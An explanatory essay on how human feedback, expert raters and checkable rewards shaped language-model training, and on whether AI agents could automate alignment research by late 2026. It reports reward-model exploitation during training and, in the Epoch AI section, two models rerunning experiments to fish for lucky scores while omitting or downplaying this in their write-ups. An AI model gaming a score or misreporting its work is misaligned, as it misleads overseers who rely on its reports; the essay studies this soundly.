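| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 31.5 → 42.0 → 43.7 | 63.4 → 59.9 → 67.3 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 76.2 → 84.3 → 87.6 | 93.6 → 94.2 → 95.5 |
| Short programs (HumanEval) | 86.2 → 83.9 → 83.9 | 95.7 → 97.2 → 95.9 |
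| Precise instructions (IFEval) | 72.8 → 81.1 → 82.4 | 82.4 → 85.0 → 86.0 |
| Chat answers, rated by an AI judge (AlpacaEval 2) | 12.4 → 33.5 → 34.5 | 30.4 → 49.8 → 51.4 |

Training on preferences had by far its largest effect on chat answers, raising the score by about 20 points in both models. This is roughly what one would expect, since AI systems supplied both the preference data and the test ratings.

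The results for competition mathematics are harder to interpret. In the small model, training on preferences added 10.5 points and training with verifiable rewards added only 1.7. In the largest model, preference training lowered the score by 3.5 points, while verifiable rewards raised it by 7.4. A mid-sized model, with 70 billion parameters, showed the same pattern as the small one. Perhaps the smaller models gained as much from the answers in the preference data as from the preferences. Some of those answers came from other language models, and DPO trains directly on the better answer in each pair, so a weak model could learn from answers better than its own.

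The last stage, which used verifiable rewards, made small gains after two other stages had already made the easier improvements. It also used only about 30,000 prompts, compared with more than 350,000 preference pairs in the preference stage. Its small gains therefore don't show that verifiable rewards are weak. In one experiment that skipped the preference stage, the model still earned as much reward on its training problems but had to move further from its starting point. It usually did better on new problems when it started from the stronger model, which had been through the preference stage.

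The gains were also narrow. The program could check only mathematics and whether the model followed precise instructions, and some of the prompts came from the training sets of the benchmarks that the researchers used for testing. The small model's average over all tests rose by just 0.4 points. OpenAI's o1 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 are better evidence of what verifiable rewards can do at scale.

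In a smaller experiment, Lambert and colleagues added a reward model's score to the reward for a correct answer, and found that the correct-answer reward worked better alone. If a program can check the answer, a reward model's estimate of what people or AI judges would prefer may only add noise.

### Ability that was already there

Most of these gains seem to come from making the model do reliably what it could already do some of the time, rather than from new ability. DeepMind's experiment allows a rough test of this. With five examples in its prompt, the untrained model solved 46% of the school mathematics problems when it gave only its most likely solution. When it wrote 96 solutions and a reward model helped choose among them, it solved 72%. The best trained version solved 69% in a single attempt.

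When the trained version could also write 96 solutions, it solved 87%. Some of that extra success may be new ability, but the untrained model could also have written correct solutions that the reward model failed to pick, so the results do not establish whether training added new ability.

Lightman and colleagues give a more extreme example. Asked to simplify tan 100° + 4 sin 100°, GPT-4's base model reached the correct answer, −√3, in about one attempt in a thousand, because it seldom chose the right sequence of identities. The reward model picked out a correct solution from 1,860 attempts. By the odds formula, correct solutions would need a reward advantage of about 7 times β to become as likely as failures. This is quite feasible, but only because the model occasionally solves the problem and there is a way to recognise correct solutions.

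The coding scores show the same pattern. Lambert and colleagues counted a HumanEval problem as solved if any of ten programs passed the tests, so the score reflects what a model can write more than what it usually writes. Preference training changed the score by no more than about 2 points in either direction, but the scores were already high, which left little room for improvement.

Even the gains in reasoning may come from a change in how models write their answers. Ivison and colleagues noticed that models trained with reinforcement learning were far more likely than those trained with DPO to work through a mathematics problem step by step without being shown how. A model that starts writing out its steps will solve more problems, whether or not it has learned any mathematics.

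These results fit Leike's forecast, which was mostly about eliciting abilities a model already has. They give little support to Cotra's assumption that human feedback on diverse tasks would scale to frontier research, because that would also require training to build new skills. But they are a limited test of that assumption. OpenAI describes GPT-4's RLHF data as vastly smaller than the base model's training text, and nobody in these studies trained a model at length on the wide range of difficult work Cotra had in mind.

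The comparisons also needed questions with known answers or judges whose preferences could be used as the score. To test a model on research proposals before and after training, developers would need graders who can tell good proposals from bad ones. If such graders were easy to find, developers could have used them for the training.

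## What the laboratories did: expert raters, then checkable rewards

Laboratories first tried to get better judgments on hard tasks by hiring raters with more expertise. Press reports describe the hiring in detail but don't measure its effect. The large measured gains came in mathematics, science and programming, starting in September 2024. The training behind these gains, where developers have described it, relied mainly on answers that a program could check. Developers still used judgments by people and AI systems, mostly for conversation and writing.

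### Paying for expertise

In the spring of 2022, some months before it released ChatGPT, OpenAI approached Invisible, a company that automated office work. Invisible's founder, Francis Pedraza, recalls in Reuters' *If your AI seems smarter, it's thanks to smarter human trainers* (2024) that early versions of ChatGPT made things up and that OpenAI wanted a partner for reinforcement learning from human feedback. By September 2024, Invisible had about 5,000 specialists in more than 100 countries, and over 1,000 contract workers served OpenAI alone.

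OpenAI was also hiring programmers. Semafor's *OpenAI has hired an army of contractors to make basic coding obsolete* (2023) reported that the company had taken on roughly 1,000 contractors in six months, in regions such as Latin America and Eastern Europe. About 40% of them were programmers who produced training data. One South American developer described a five-hour unpaid test in which he had to explain in writing how he would approach a problem, and then solve it. If he found a bug, he had to describe the bug and the correction instead of simply fixing it. Most such contractors had no computer science degree, so they were working programmers more than leading experts.

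Pay depended on the subject. Reuters reported that Labelbox, another supplier of training data, paid from $15 an hour for basic topics to $200 for subjects like quantum physics, while Invisible paid up to $40. Older data-labelling work had sometimes paid as little as $2. Ivan Zhang, a co-founder of the AI company Cohere, said undergraduates had been good enough a year earlier, but the company now used licensed physicians, financial analysts and accountants.

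The benefit of this spending is much harder to establish. Neither report compares a model that learned from specialists with one that learned from generalists, and Pedraza was describing a service he sells. Trainers also did more than rate. DT Next's *Now hiring sophisticated part time chatbot tutors* reports that they both write answers and rate a chatbot's responses, and the programmers' explanations look more like demonstrations than ratings. Laboratories could see their own results and kept paying, which is some evidence that expert data helped, but it doesn't show that the ratings in particular did.

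### o1: large gains in some subjects

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, a model that writes a long chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) compared o1 with GPT-4o, the company's existing chat model, and with o1-preview, an early version of o1. The table gives scores for a single attempt, except for the programming contests.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
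|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 44.6% | 74.4% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 50.6% | 73.3% | 77.3% |
| – physics questions | 59.5% | 89.4% | 92.8% |
| – chemistry questions | 40.2% | 59.9% | 64.7% |
| – biology questions | 61.6% | 65.9% | 69.2% |
| Codeforces (programming contests), share of human competitors beaten | 11% | 62% | 89% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 88.0% | 92.3% | 90.8% |

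On the science questions, o1 also did better than the PhD experts OpenAI recruited for comparison. It gained 33 points in physics but only 8 in biology, perhaps because more of the physics questions need a long calculation.

OpenAI still used learned judges. When o1 wrote 1,000 solutions to each AIME problem and a learned scoring function ranked them, its score rose to 93%. A version with extra training in programming entered the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, which allowed 50 submissions per problem. It scored 213 points with submissions that OpenAI's system selected using tests and a learned score. Random selection would have given about 156. When OpenAI raised the limit to 10,000 submissions, the model scored 362, above the gold medal threshold. So the model could often write a winning program that the system failed to select.

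OpenAI also ran a test much closer to RLHF, in which its trainers compared anonymous answers from o1-preview and GPT-4o to difficult open-ended requests. They preferred o1-preview by a large margin in data analysis, coding and mathematics, but not on some natural-language tasks. The new training had therefore helped most in the subjects where answers are easiest to check, even when people judged them.

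But o1 is poor evidence about which reward was responsible. OpenAI described the method only as large-scale reinforcement learning that teaches the model to use its chain of thought productively. *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought*, a news summary from the time, says the company had not disclosed details of the models' size, architecture or training. It also says the training rewarded desired reasoning steps and alignment with human values and expectations, so judged rewards may well have contributed.

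### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

The Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, in January 2025 and published far more about it. The fullest account is *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) published a shorter version in *Nature* that September as *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*.

The cleanest experiment was the training of a sister model, R1-Zero. DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model with 671 billion parameters, without demonstrations. DeepSeek's set of reasoning problems had about 26,000 in mathematics, 17,000 in programming, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles. One reward was for correctness, which a program checked by comparing the final answer with a reference answer or running the code against tests. A second, equally weighted reward was for using the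 right format. Neither reward depended on whether the reasoning was sound. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because it was hard to determine whether they were correct.

For each problem the model wrote 16 answers, and training compared them with one another. Each answer received an "advantage":

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of answer $i$, and std is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the 16 rewards vary. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose every answer has the right format, a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. If 4 of the 16 are correct, each correct answer gets +1.7 and each wrong one −0.6. If only one is correct, it gets +3.9, so the method strongly favours rare successes. If none is correct, all 16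 rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the problem.

During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking a majority vote over several attempts raised it to 86.7%. On the hardest of the MATH benchmark's five difficulty levels, accuracy rose from about 55% to 90%. The model's answers grew much longer, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as common. Guo and colleagues had given the model no examples of checking its own work, and attributed this behavior to the reinforcement learning.

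Cost helps explain why laboratories liked this method. R1-Zero's training ran for 10,400 steps with 512 answers each, or about 5.3 million graded answers. If people paid $40 an hour had spent ten minutes on each answer, the grading would have cost about $35 million. DeepSeek estimated that all the computing for the run cost $202,000. RLHF avoids most human grading by using a reward model, but DeepSeek thought the reward model was the problem.

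### Why DeepSeek kept learned rewards out of reasoning

According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the researchers avoided learned reward models for reasoning, both those that score the final answer and those that score individual steps, because the model being trained learns to exploit them during large-scale reinforcement learning. Retraining the reward model to prevent this would have required more computing power and complicated the process.

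Step grading matters because Lightman and colleagues had done well with step labels at OpenAI, though they did not train a model against them. DeepSeek tried step grading and listed it among its unsuccessful attempts. The graders were good at picking the best of several answers, but the benefit was small compared with the extra computation during training. DeepSeek also reported that steps in general reasoning are hard to define and hard to check, that automatic labels may be poor, and that human labels do not scale. It added that its failure did not prove the approach unworkable.

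An outside researcher quoted in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* gives another reason: people's reading preferences are subjective, whereas mathematics and code have verifiable answers. Subjectivity is probably not the main problem, though. The correctness of a step in a calculation is objective, yet DeepSeek still expected models to exploit a learned grader of steps.

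R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. R1 therefore went through a longer training process. It began with a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, followed by reinforcement learning on checkable problems, then about 800,000 further examples, and finally 1,700 steps of reinforcement learning with mixed rewards. People helped rewrite and verify the first examples, so R1 depended on human work, although very little of that work was rating.

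DeepSeek used preference rewards only in the last 400 of those 1,700 steps. It trained the reward model for helpfulness on pairs of answers compared by another model, DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek instructed that model to write its own answer first, look for mistakes in both answers in the pair, and then consider whether each was helpful, relevant and concise. The model judged every pair four times with the order shuffled, and DeepSeek kept only the pairs with a clear winner, about 66,000. DeepSeek trained a separate reward model on answers it had labelled safe or unsafe under its guidelines.

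The researchers kept this part short because, in an earlier run with the helpfulness reward model, the reward had kept rising while the model's results on Codeforces fell. Stiennon and colleagues had found the same problem with summaries in 2020.

DeepSeek-V3 is also a useful comparison, because it comes from the same base model as R1 but had ordinary post-training.

| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | R1-Zero | R1 before the final stage | R1 |
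|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 39.2 | 77.9 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 59.1 | 75.8 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| Codeforces rating | 1,134 | 1,444 | 1,746 | 2,029 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 42.0 | 43.2 | 45.6 | 49.2 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 86.1 | 46.6 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat, AI judge) | 70.0 | 24.7 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| Arena-Hard (difficult requests, AI judge) | 85.5 | 53.6 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

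R1-Zero was about as good at mathematics as the finished R1, but far worse than V3 at following instructions and answering open-ended requests. On IFEval it scored below even its own base model's 58.6. The gains from training on checkable problems did not carry over to those tasks. The final stage of training brought the large gains in chat, but its effect on Codeforces is harder to interpret because all 1,700 steps also included checkable problems.

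### How much of the gain came from the reward

Several other things changed along with the reward, most clearly the amount of computation used at answer time. On a set of competition problems from 2024, R1 solved 61.8% and used an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem, while GPT-4o solved 24.7% with 711 tokens.

Giving the older model, GPT-4o, more attempts does not close the gap. A majority vote over 64 answers raised its AIME score only from 9.3% to 13.4%. If those answers were about as long as its answers to the other problems, the 64 attempts took some 45,000 tokens, several times what R1 normally used. In a single long attempt, a model can notice a mistake and go back, which independent short attempts do not allow. R1-Zero had learned to do this, and both its accuracy and its answer length jumped when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length late in training. Longer thinking therefore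 seems to be how the training produces the gain, rather than a rival explanation for it.

A stronger base model might explain part of o1's lead over GPT-4o, since OpenAI did not disclose how the two are related, but it cannot explain R1's lead over V3. The base model does matter a great deal to whether the training works. DeepSeek's first attempts, with models of 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, produced no meaningful improvement on AIME, and the method began to work well when the company moved to larger models.

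R1-Zero may also have picked up some of its habits of reasoning from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek collected the base model's training text from the web and e-books, and it acknowledged that some web pages contained many answers by OpenAI's models. To test this, the researchers trained Qwen2-Math-7B, which had come out in August 2024, before o1. It reached 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the version with ordinary instruction training. On the 2025 exam, which was written later, the scores were 18.1% and 4.6%. The scores are modest, but the improvement did not depend on copying o1. The result also shows that a model with only 7 billion parameters can benefit if its training includes enough mathematics.

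None of these studies gave preference training the same number of steps and the same room for long answers, on the same problems, as training with checkable rewards. V3 can't serve as the comparison because it was not trained only on preferences; it also had demonstrations and its own reinforcement learning. The results therefore show that checkable rewards work very well for problems that have them, but not how far human feedback would have got on those problems. DeepSeek's reason for not trying was that a model would exploit the learned judge, as sceptics of plain RLHF had predicted.

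Gains were also larger where answers could be checked quickly. DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on real software engineering because testing each answer took too long. R1 scored 7 points higher than V3 on SWE-bench Verified and 41 points higher on AIME.

### New ability, or old ability made reliable

Researchers still dispute whether this kind of training teaches a model anything new. Much of the argument relies on a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If training raises pass@1 but leaves pass@k unchanged for a large k, the model has become more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally, which researchers call sharpening. If pass@k also rises, the model can solve problems that it previously could not solve, or almost never solved.

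Several papers from 2025, including work by Yue and colleagues, argued that reinforcement learning on checkable answers mostly sharpens abilities the base model already has. *DeepSeek-R1* suggests something similar in places. It states that base models already have substantial potential for complex reasoning, and that V3-Base had been trained on enough mathematics and code to produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from.

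The most direct evidence on the other side comes from *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, by Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026). They trained a model with 1 billion parameters from scratch, saved copies along the way, and gave the copies different kinds of further training on mathematics problems. Applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model substantially raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark. One very early copy went from about 2% to about 18% at pass@1. When they trained a copy on demonstrations first, as most laboratories do, reinforcement learning still raised pass@1 but lowered pass@32. They concluded that the demonstrations narrow what a model tries, and that the sharpening in earlier work comes from this order of training.

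That explains the earlier results well, but it is less convincing as proof of new ability, because 32 attempts is not many. A model that solves a problem once in 100 attempts has only a 28% chance of solving it within 32 attempts, but a 92% chance within 256. If training makes that model solve the problem every time, pass@32 rises sharply even though the model could already solve it.

Other results in the paper suggest that the base model sets much of the limit on performance. On harder competition problems, direct reinforcement learning did worse than imitation until the researchers added 10 billion tokens of mathematical and other reasoning-heavy text to the base model's training, after which it did about as well. Making the model four times larger raised its scores but hardly changed how much reinforcement learning added to them. With about 23 worked solutions per problem instead of one,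 plain imitation scored higher than reinforcement learning at pass@8 and pass@32.

This evidence comes from a small model and mostly school mathematics, so it cannot settle what happens in models hundreds of times larger with far longer training. The distinction between sharpening existing skills and building new ones also becomes less useful in practice as the base model's chance of success falls. If a base model would need a million attempts to find a proof, and the trained model finds it in ten, most people would say that the trained model has learned to do something. Sharpening on this scale is close to the elicitation that Leike had in mind. The 2026 results also make the skill-building that Cotra assumed more plausible for checkable rewards than it looked in 2025, but they don't involve human feedback.

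### Written criteria as a substitute for checks

Most professional work has no answer key, so laboratories soon returned to human judgment for it, this time as written criteria. beSpacific's *Laid-off lawyers, history PhDs, scientists now part of a miserable gig economy* excerpts a 2026 article from The Verge and New York Magazine about the change. According to the article, training on people's grades had produced chatbots that were good at sounding smart but too unreliable to be useful, except in software, where a program could test the code. AI companies then paid professionals billions of dollars in total to write exacting criteria for good work in other fields.

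Expert hiring is now on a far larger scale than in 2022. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) reports that Mercor, a company founded in 2023, pays around 30,000 people by the hour to train models, often for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They include lawyers, doctors, osteopaths and cooks. WDEF's *Workers are getting paid to teach AI how to do their jobs* gives the average pay for Mercor's training jobs as $105 an hour. Like the figures for the earlier hiring, these reflect what laboratories think expertise is worth but don't measure its effect.

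A rater has to read every pair of answers, whereas an expert can write down once what a good answer must contain, and a model can then apply those criteria to any number of answers. But experts can only write down standards they can put into words, so the criteria may miss the hard-to-state intuitions for which Bai and colleagues had thought ratings most promising.

R1's final stage produced a measured result of roughly this kind, although the criteria were very general. The rewards were based on DeepSeek-V3's verdicts, and the requests included creative writing, editing and role-play, which have no checkable answer. R1 gained 25.5 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 16.7 on Arena-Hard during that stage.

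These gains are less impressive than they look, because GPT-4-Turbo judged both tests. DeepSeek had also taken its training judge's instructions from Arena-Hard itself, so R1 was trained on criteria very similar to the test's. Human votes provide some evidence in R1's favour. A week after its release, it shared first place on Chatbot Arena in a ranking of users' votes that corrects for style. However, that ranking covers the whole model and does not measure what the final 400 steps contributed.

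This matches the earlier expectation only loosely. OpenAI had hoped to train models on the judgments of people assisted by AI systems. At DeepSeek, an AI system made the comparisons for helpfulness, and people decided what it should look for. DeepSeek also didn't train a second copy of R1 on unaided human ratings, so we can't tell from the experiment whether one kind of judgment trains better models than another. Most role-play and editing is also easy enough for any careful reader to judge. The result fits Cotra's scenario of mixed human and automatic rewards somewhat better, although she had expected human feedback to matter more than it did for R1.

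DeepSeek doubted that this approach could be taken much further. It found that a model could reliably check a short answer against a reference answer, but that this did not generalise well to long or open-ended writing. For tasks with no reliable reward, it used human-annotated examples and only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning, and it called scaling up the method on such tasks an open challenge.

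Leike, by then at Anthropic, gave a mixed account of 2025 in *Alignment is not solved*. Judged rewards had helped to correct some bad behaviour. To stop models from taking harmful actions when working on their own, his colleagues made new demonstrations, new prompts for reinforcement learning and synthetic data for reward models. From Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards, the rate of these actions in their tests was essentially zero. Leike did not separate the effects of these three changes. People can also recognise most of this behaviour when they see it.

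He reported that his team had not made much progress on hard fuzzy tasks, which are much closer to what he had hoped to reach in 2022, although its scalable oversight research had focused on them for much of the year. The team did not really know why. Its best guess was that the fuzzy tasks it had labels for do not benefit from reasoning, so methods that rely on reasoning helped little.

For some areas of research, Leike suggested writing a careful list of criteria, training models against it, and revising it until they could not easily exploit it. This could well produce better criteria than any expert would write on a first attempt. But before each revision, someone has to notice that a high-scoring answer is bad, which is easy when the answer is nonsense and much harder when it is a plausible research plan.

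## Research work as the test case

The boldest expectation was that human feedback and AI-assisted evaluation would lead to an automated alignment researcher. By December 2026 nobody had shown one that could take over nearly all of the work. AI agents did much of the engineering in AI research and made progress on alignment problems with a clear score, but they did badly when they had to decide for themselves how to pursue an open question. Developers had also trained these agents in several ways, so it is hard to credit even the successes to human feedback.

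### The end of the Superalignment team

OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted about ten months. Its best-known result, published in December 2023, came from experiments in which small models supervised large ones. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI. Leike wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. People familiar with the team told journalists that it never received the 20% of computing power OpenAI had promised.

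OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members into other research groups. Leike joined Anthropic the same month to continue similar work, and Schulman, who had co-written OpenAI's 2022 alignment plan, followed in August. The CriticGPT study came out in June, after the team was dissolved.

The plan therefore lasted less than a quarter of its four-year term, which runs until July 2027, so its end is weak evidence about whether the methods would have worked. In January 2026, Leike wrote in *Alignment is not solved* that aligning models whose actions people can no longer understand was still unsolved.

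### An intern by September 2026

In October 2025, OpenAI set new target dates for automating research. Bellan (2025), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028*, reported that the company expected an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a fully automated researcher by 2028. The target for the automated researcher was March 2028, eight months after the Superalignment team was due to finish its work with the help of such a researcher.

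When the first date arrived, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that the company had met the target by its own measurements. It defined a research intern as a system that works under people's direction and can complete clearly specified pieces of research, some of which would take a skilled researcher several days. This definition does not include choosing what to study. People at OpenAI still set the priorities and judged which ideas and results to pursue, and very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

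By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were doing 3.1 working days of effort for every day of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. Over the preceding six months, people stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

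An AI classifier decided whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI counted only tasks for which it could establish the outcome. That is sensible for a success rate, but it leaves out the tasks that are hardest to judge, which the old expectation was about.

OpenAI published further figures in November. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help. They did well at checking training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs a finished model. These results are compatible with the September announcement, since an intern may ask for help, but the agents seem to need a lot of it.

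According to The Decoder, Anthropic said in June 2026 that Claude could handle the incremental work between major changes of approach, and that people made only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction. That percentage doesn't measure how important the decisions were, since one choice of what to study can matter more than hundreds of choices about how to study it.

AI help seems to be speeding up research as a whole. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, studied the effect at Anthropic in autumn 2026. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR concluded that model capabilities had advanced at about twice the earlier rate since October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. A laboratory could double the rate at which capabilities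 advance without learning any faster how to make its models trustworthy.

### Leike's account

Leike's January 2026 post is useful because he made many of the original forecasts and then spent years trying to make them come true, but he works for a company that sells the models he describes. He said he was more optimistic about alignment than ever, despite his team's lack of progress on hard fuzzy tasks.

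His 2023 prediction had held up well for ordinary machine-learning work. At the start of 2025 his team wrote most of its research code by hand. A year later Claude wrote almost all of it, ran standard experiments mostly on its own, and read most of the transcripts of model behaviour. Claude models from 3.7 Sonnet onwards had passed the brainstorming interview that the alignment team gives to job candidates. In an informal poll, alignment managers said they would give up 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI assistants and coding tools.

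These are large changes, but a manager in the poll who would give up a quarter of the team for the tools does not yet see them as a replacement for the rest.

In 2023, Leike wanted to automate at least 99% of research tasks, including the choice of experiments. In 2026, he argued that automating everything except decisions based on research taste would still help enormously, because those decisions took up only a very small fraction of his team's time.

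The arithmetic partly supports him. Suppose these decisions take 5% of the team's time and agents do the rest instantly. Research could then go at most 20 times as fast (1/0.05). But the time these decisions take is a poor measure of their value, because a badly chosen question wastes all the work that follows. OpenAI also expects that, as other tasks disappear, its researchers will spend a growing share of their effort on those that are hardest to automate.

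### Can alignment research be made measurable?

Leike did not think the failure on fuzzy tasks had to hold up automated alignment research. Many parts of the field, he argued, already have a score that agents can try to improve:

- For scalable oversight and weak-to-strong generalisation, researchers can use the performance gap recovered.
- For the models that companies release, one AI agent can try to provoke misbehaviour while another judges the transcript.
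- For control, meaning safeguards that should work even if a model is misaligned, AI systems can attack the safeguards and count how often they get through.

Where no score exists, he suggested collecting demonstrations of good research taste and training on them. Agents could also try many ideas, including ones a person with taste would skip, then filter the findings and repeat the most interesting experiments several times.

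Measuring the performance gap recovered requires correct labels, which are missing for the problems that people cannot judge. Anthropic's agents had done very well on this measure with small models, but the method that researchers then tried on a production model brought no detectable gain. Leike warned that once people no longer understand what models do, improving them will feel like chasing a score on a test that developers cannot look at and do not fully trust.

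A commenter on the post raised a different problem, which is that if copies of one model, or a few similar models, do the research for an entire field, they may all make the same mistake and leave nobody to notice it. The commenter argued that people trust science because separate groups make different mistakes and criticise one another, not because every researcher has excellent judgment.

The commenter also doubted that developers could isolate the fuzzy parts and check them separately. A model writing a new codebase makes dozens of small judgments, such as which results to plot and which patterns are worth flagging. The errors could become more common as models pass human ability, since they would have less human work to learn from and their training would depend more on preference data.

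This objection seriously weakens one of Leike's remedies, which is to repeat experiments. Repetition catches lucky results, but it doesn't remove a flaw in the experiment's design. Hiring more raters had the same limit when they shared a misconception. A high score on an independent test is better protection, so it matters how many alignment problems have such a test.

### Two papers that the agents could not write

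*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on research questions from two unpublished papers. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how far developers can control them. The other was about detecting when the data given to a model for tables no longer resembles its training data. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model calls, further credit for experiments and full web access. The papers' original authors then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

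The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Most of the collaborators the researchers surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not fix. The researchers still rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents started with sensible hypotheses, similar to the authors' first ideas, but dropped them after small tests on hand-picked or synthetic data. One had planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on an approach after five. Both finished with more than half of their budget for model calls unspent.

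Another AI system reviewed the drafts over about fifteen rounds and never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. In response, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims, but they needed to start again.

Kirgis and colleagues think this may suggest that AI is better at judging research than at doing it. Leike's whole plan depended on judging being easier than doing. If AI reviewers can reliably recognise good research, developers could use their verdicts as a reward. But both papers were poor, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as reliable. Another reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and the agents gave its opinion too much weight.

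The researchers repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from the rival company OpenAI, and saw nearly all the same failures. This gives some support to the worry about correlated errors and makes it less likely that the failures came from one model or one set of tools.

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew that an AI system had written the work, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. The agents' papers were bad enough that this probably did not change the outcome, but it would matter more for a borderline paper.

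Results on judgment are also improving. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a test in which METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, a common task in alignment research. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, but METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". Models from a year earlier had been clearly below it.

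### A score does not always help

An experiment by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, suggests that the lack of an automatic check does not fully explain these failures. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that the group asked two models to invent a better way of training a language model, with a clear measure of success. The standard for comparison was self-distillation policy optimization, a recent human invention that neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

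Each model had 3,000 GPU-hours. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's improvement on a generous reading, and 15% after correcting for how much its method slowed training. That gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Claude Fable 5 found no real improvement.

Both models also reran nearly identical experiments until one scored better by chance. Fable 5 described its own reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol left its reruns out of its write-up entirely, so anyone relying on the two write-ups would have been misled. Kirgis and colleagues found no comparable tricks in their agents' logs, perhaps because those agents had no single score to raise.

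Newer models that had probably read about the human method did better but still didn't match it. GPT-6 Astra rebuilt part of the method, and Fable 5.1 tried it but abandoned it after several failed experiments. So part of the difficulty was carrying out an idea, not just having one. In its own tests, the AI company Prime Intellect found that none of the agents' runs produced a fundamentally new method and that the winning ingredients all resembled existing ones.

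### Reducing known alignment failures

Agents did much better when the problem was well understood and they could combine known methods. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner describe agents that trained small language models to avoid ten failures, including sycophancy, deception and invented facts. Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour and received a score.

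The researchers took several precautions against a misleading score. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the combined score fell to zero if a model made no progress on any one of them. The agents never saw the test questions. Another AI system read their code for shortcuts, such as copying answers from a stronger model, and the researchers kept one benchmark hidden altogether.

On all ten failures, the highest-scoring method also improved results on the hidden benchmark. The selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. When agents had only one benchmark to improve, the gains did not carry over, so the variety of tests was essential.

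Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours to develop them. The ideas covered seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. Agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

The contest was uneven because the human researchers could not test and improve their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues take the result as evidence for a division of labour in which people choose or build the benchmarks and agents search for methods. Anthropic adds that the training may have damaged abilities nobody measured, and that the researchers did not test whether the improvements survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks.

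This is useful alignment research by AI systems, and it fits Leike's argument that a good score can replace judgment. But people needed judgment to build the benchmarks, because they had to know what sycophancy or deception looks like before they could write tests for it. Chen and colleagues chose these failures partly because they can be measured, and contrasted them with scalable oversight, which they call hard to supervise. Leike had listed scalable oversight as a measurable problem. Both can be right, since researchers can score an oversight method on questions with known answers but not on the questions they want to use it for.

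### Proofs that a program can check

Mathematics shows how far AI can take research when a machine can check the result. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in the subject. The proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can break down, with speeds becoming infinite, when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Software has checked the proof, so its correctness does not depend on a human judge finding it convincing.

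Early in 2025, DeepSeek still considered proofs too hard to check for use in training. Formal proof languages remove this obstacle by requiring every step to be written in a form that a program can verify. Verifiable tasks now include research that very few people could have judged unaided.

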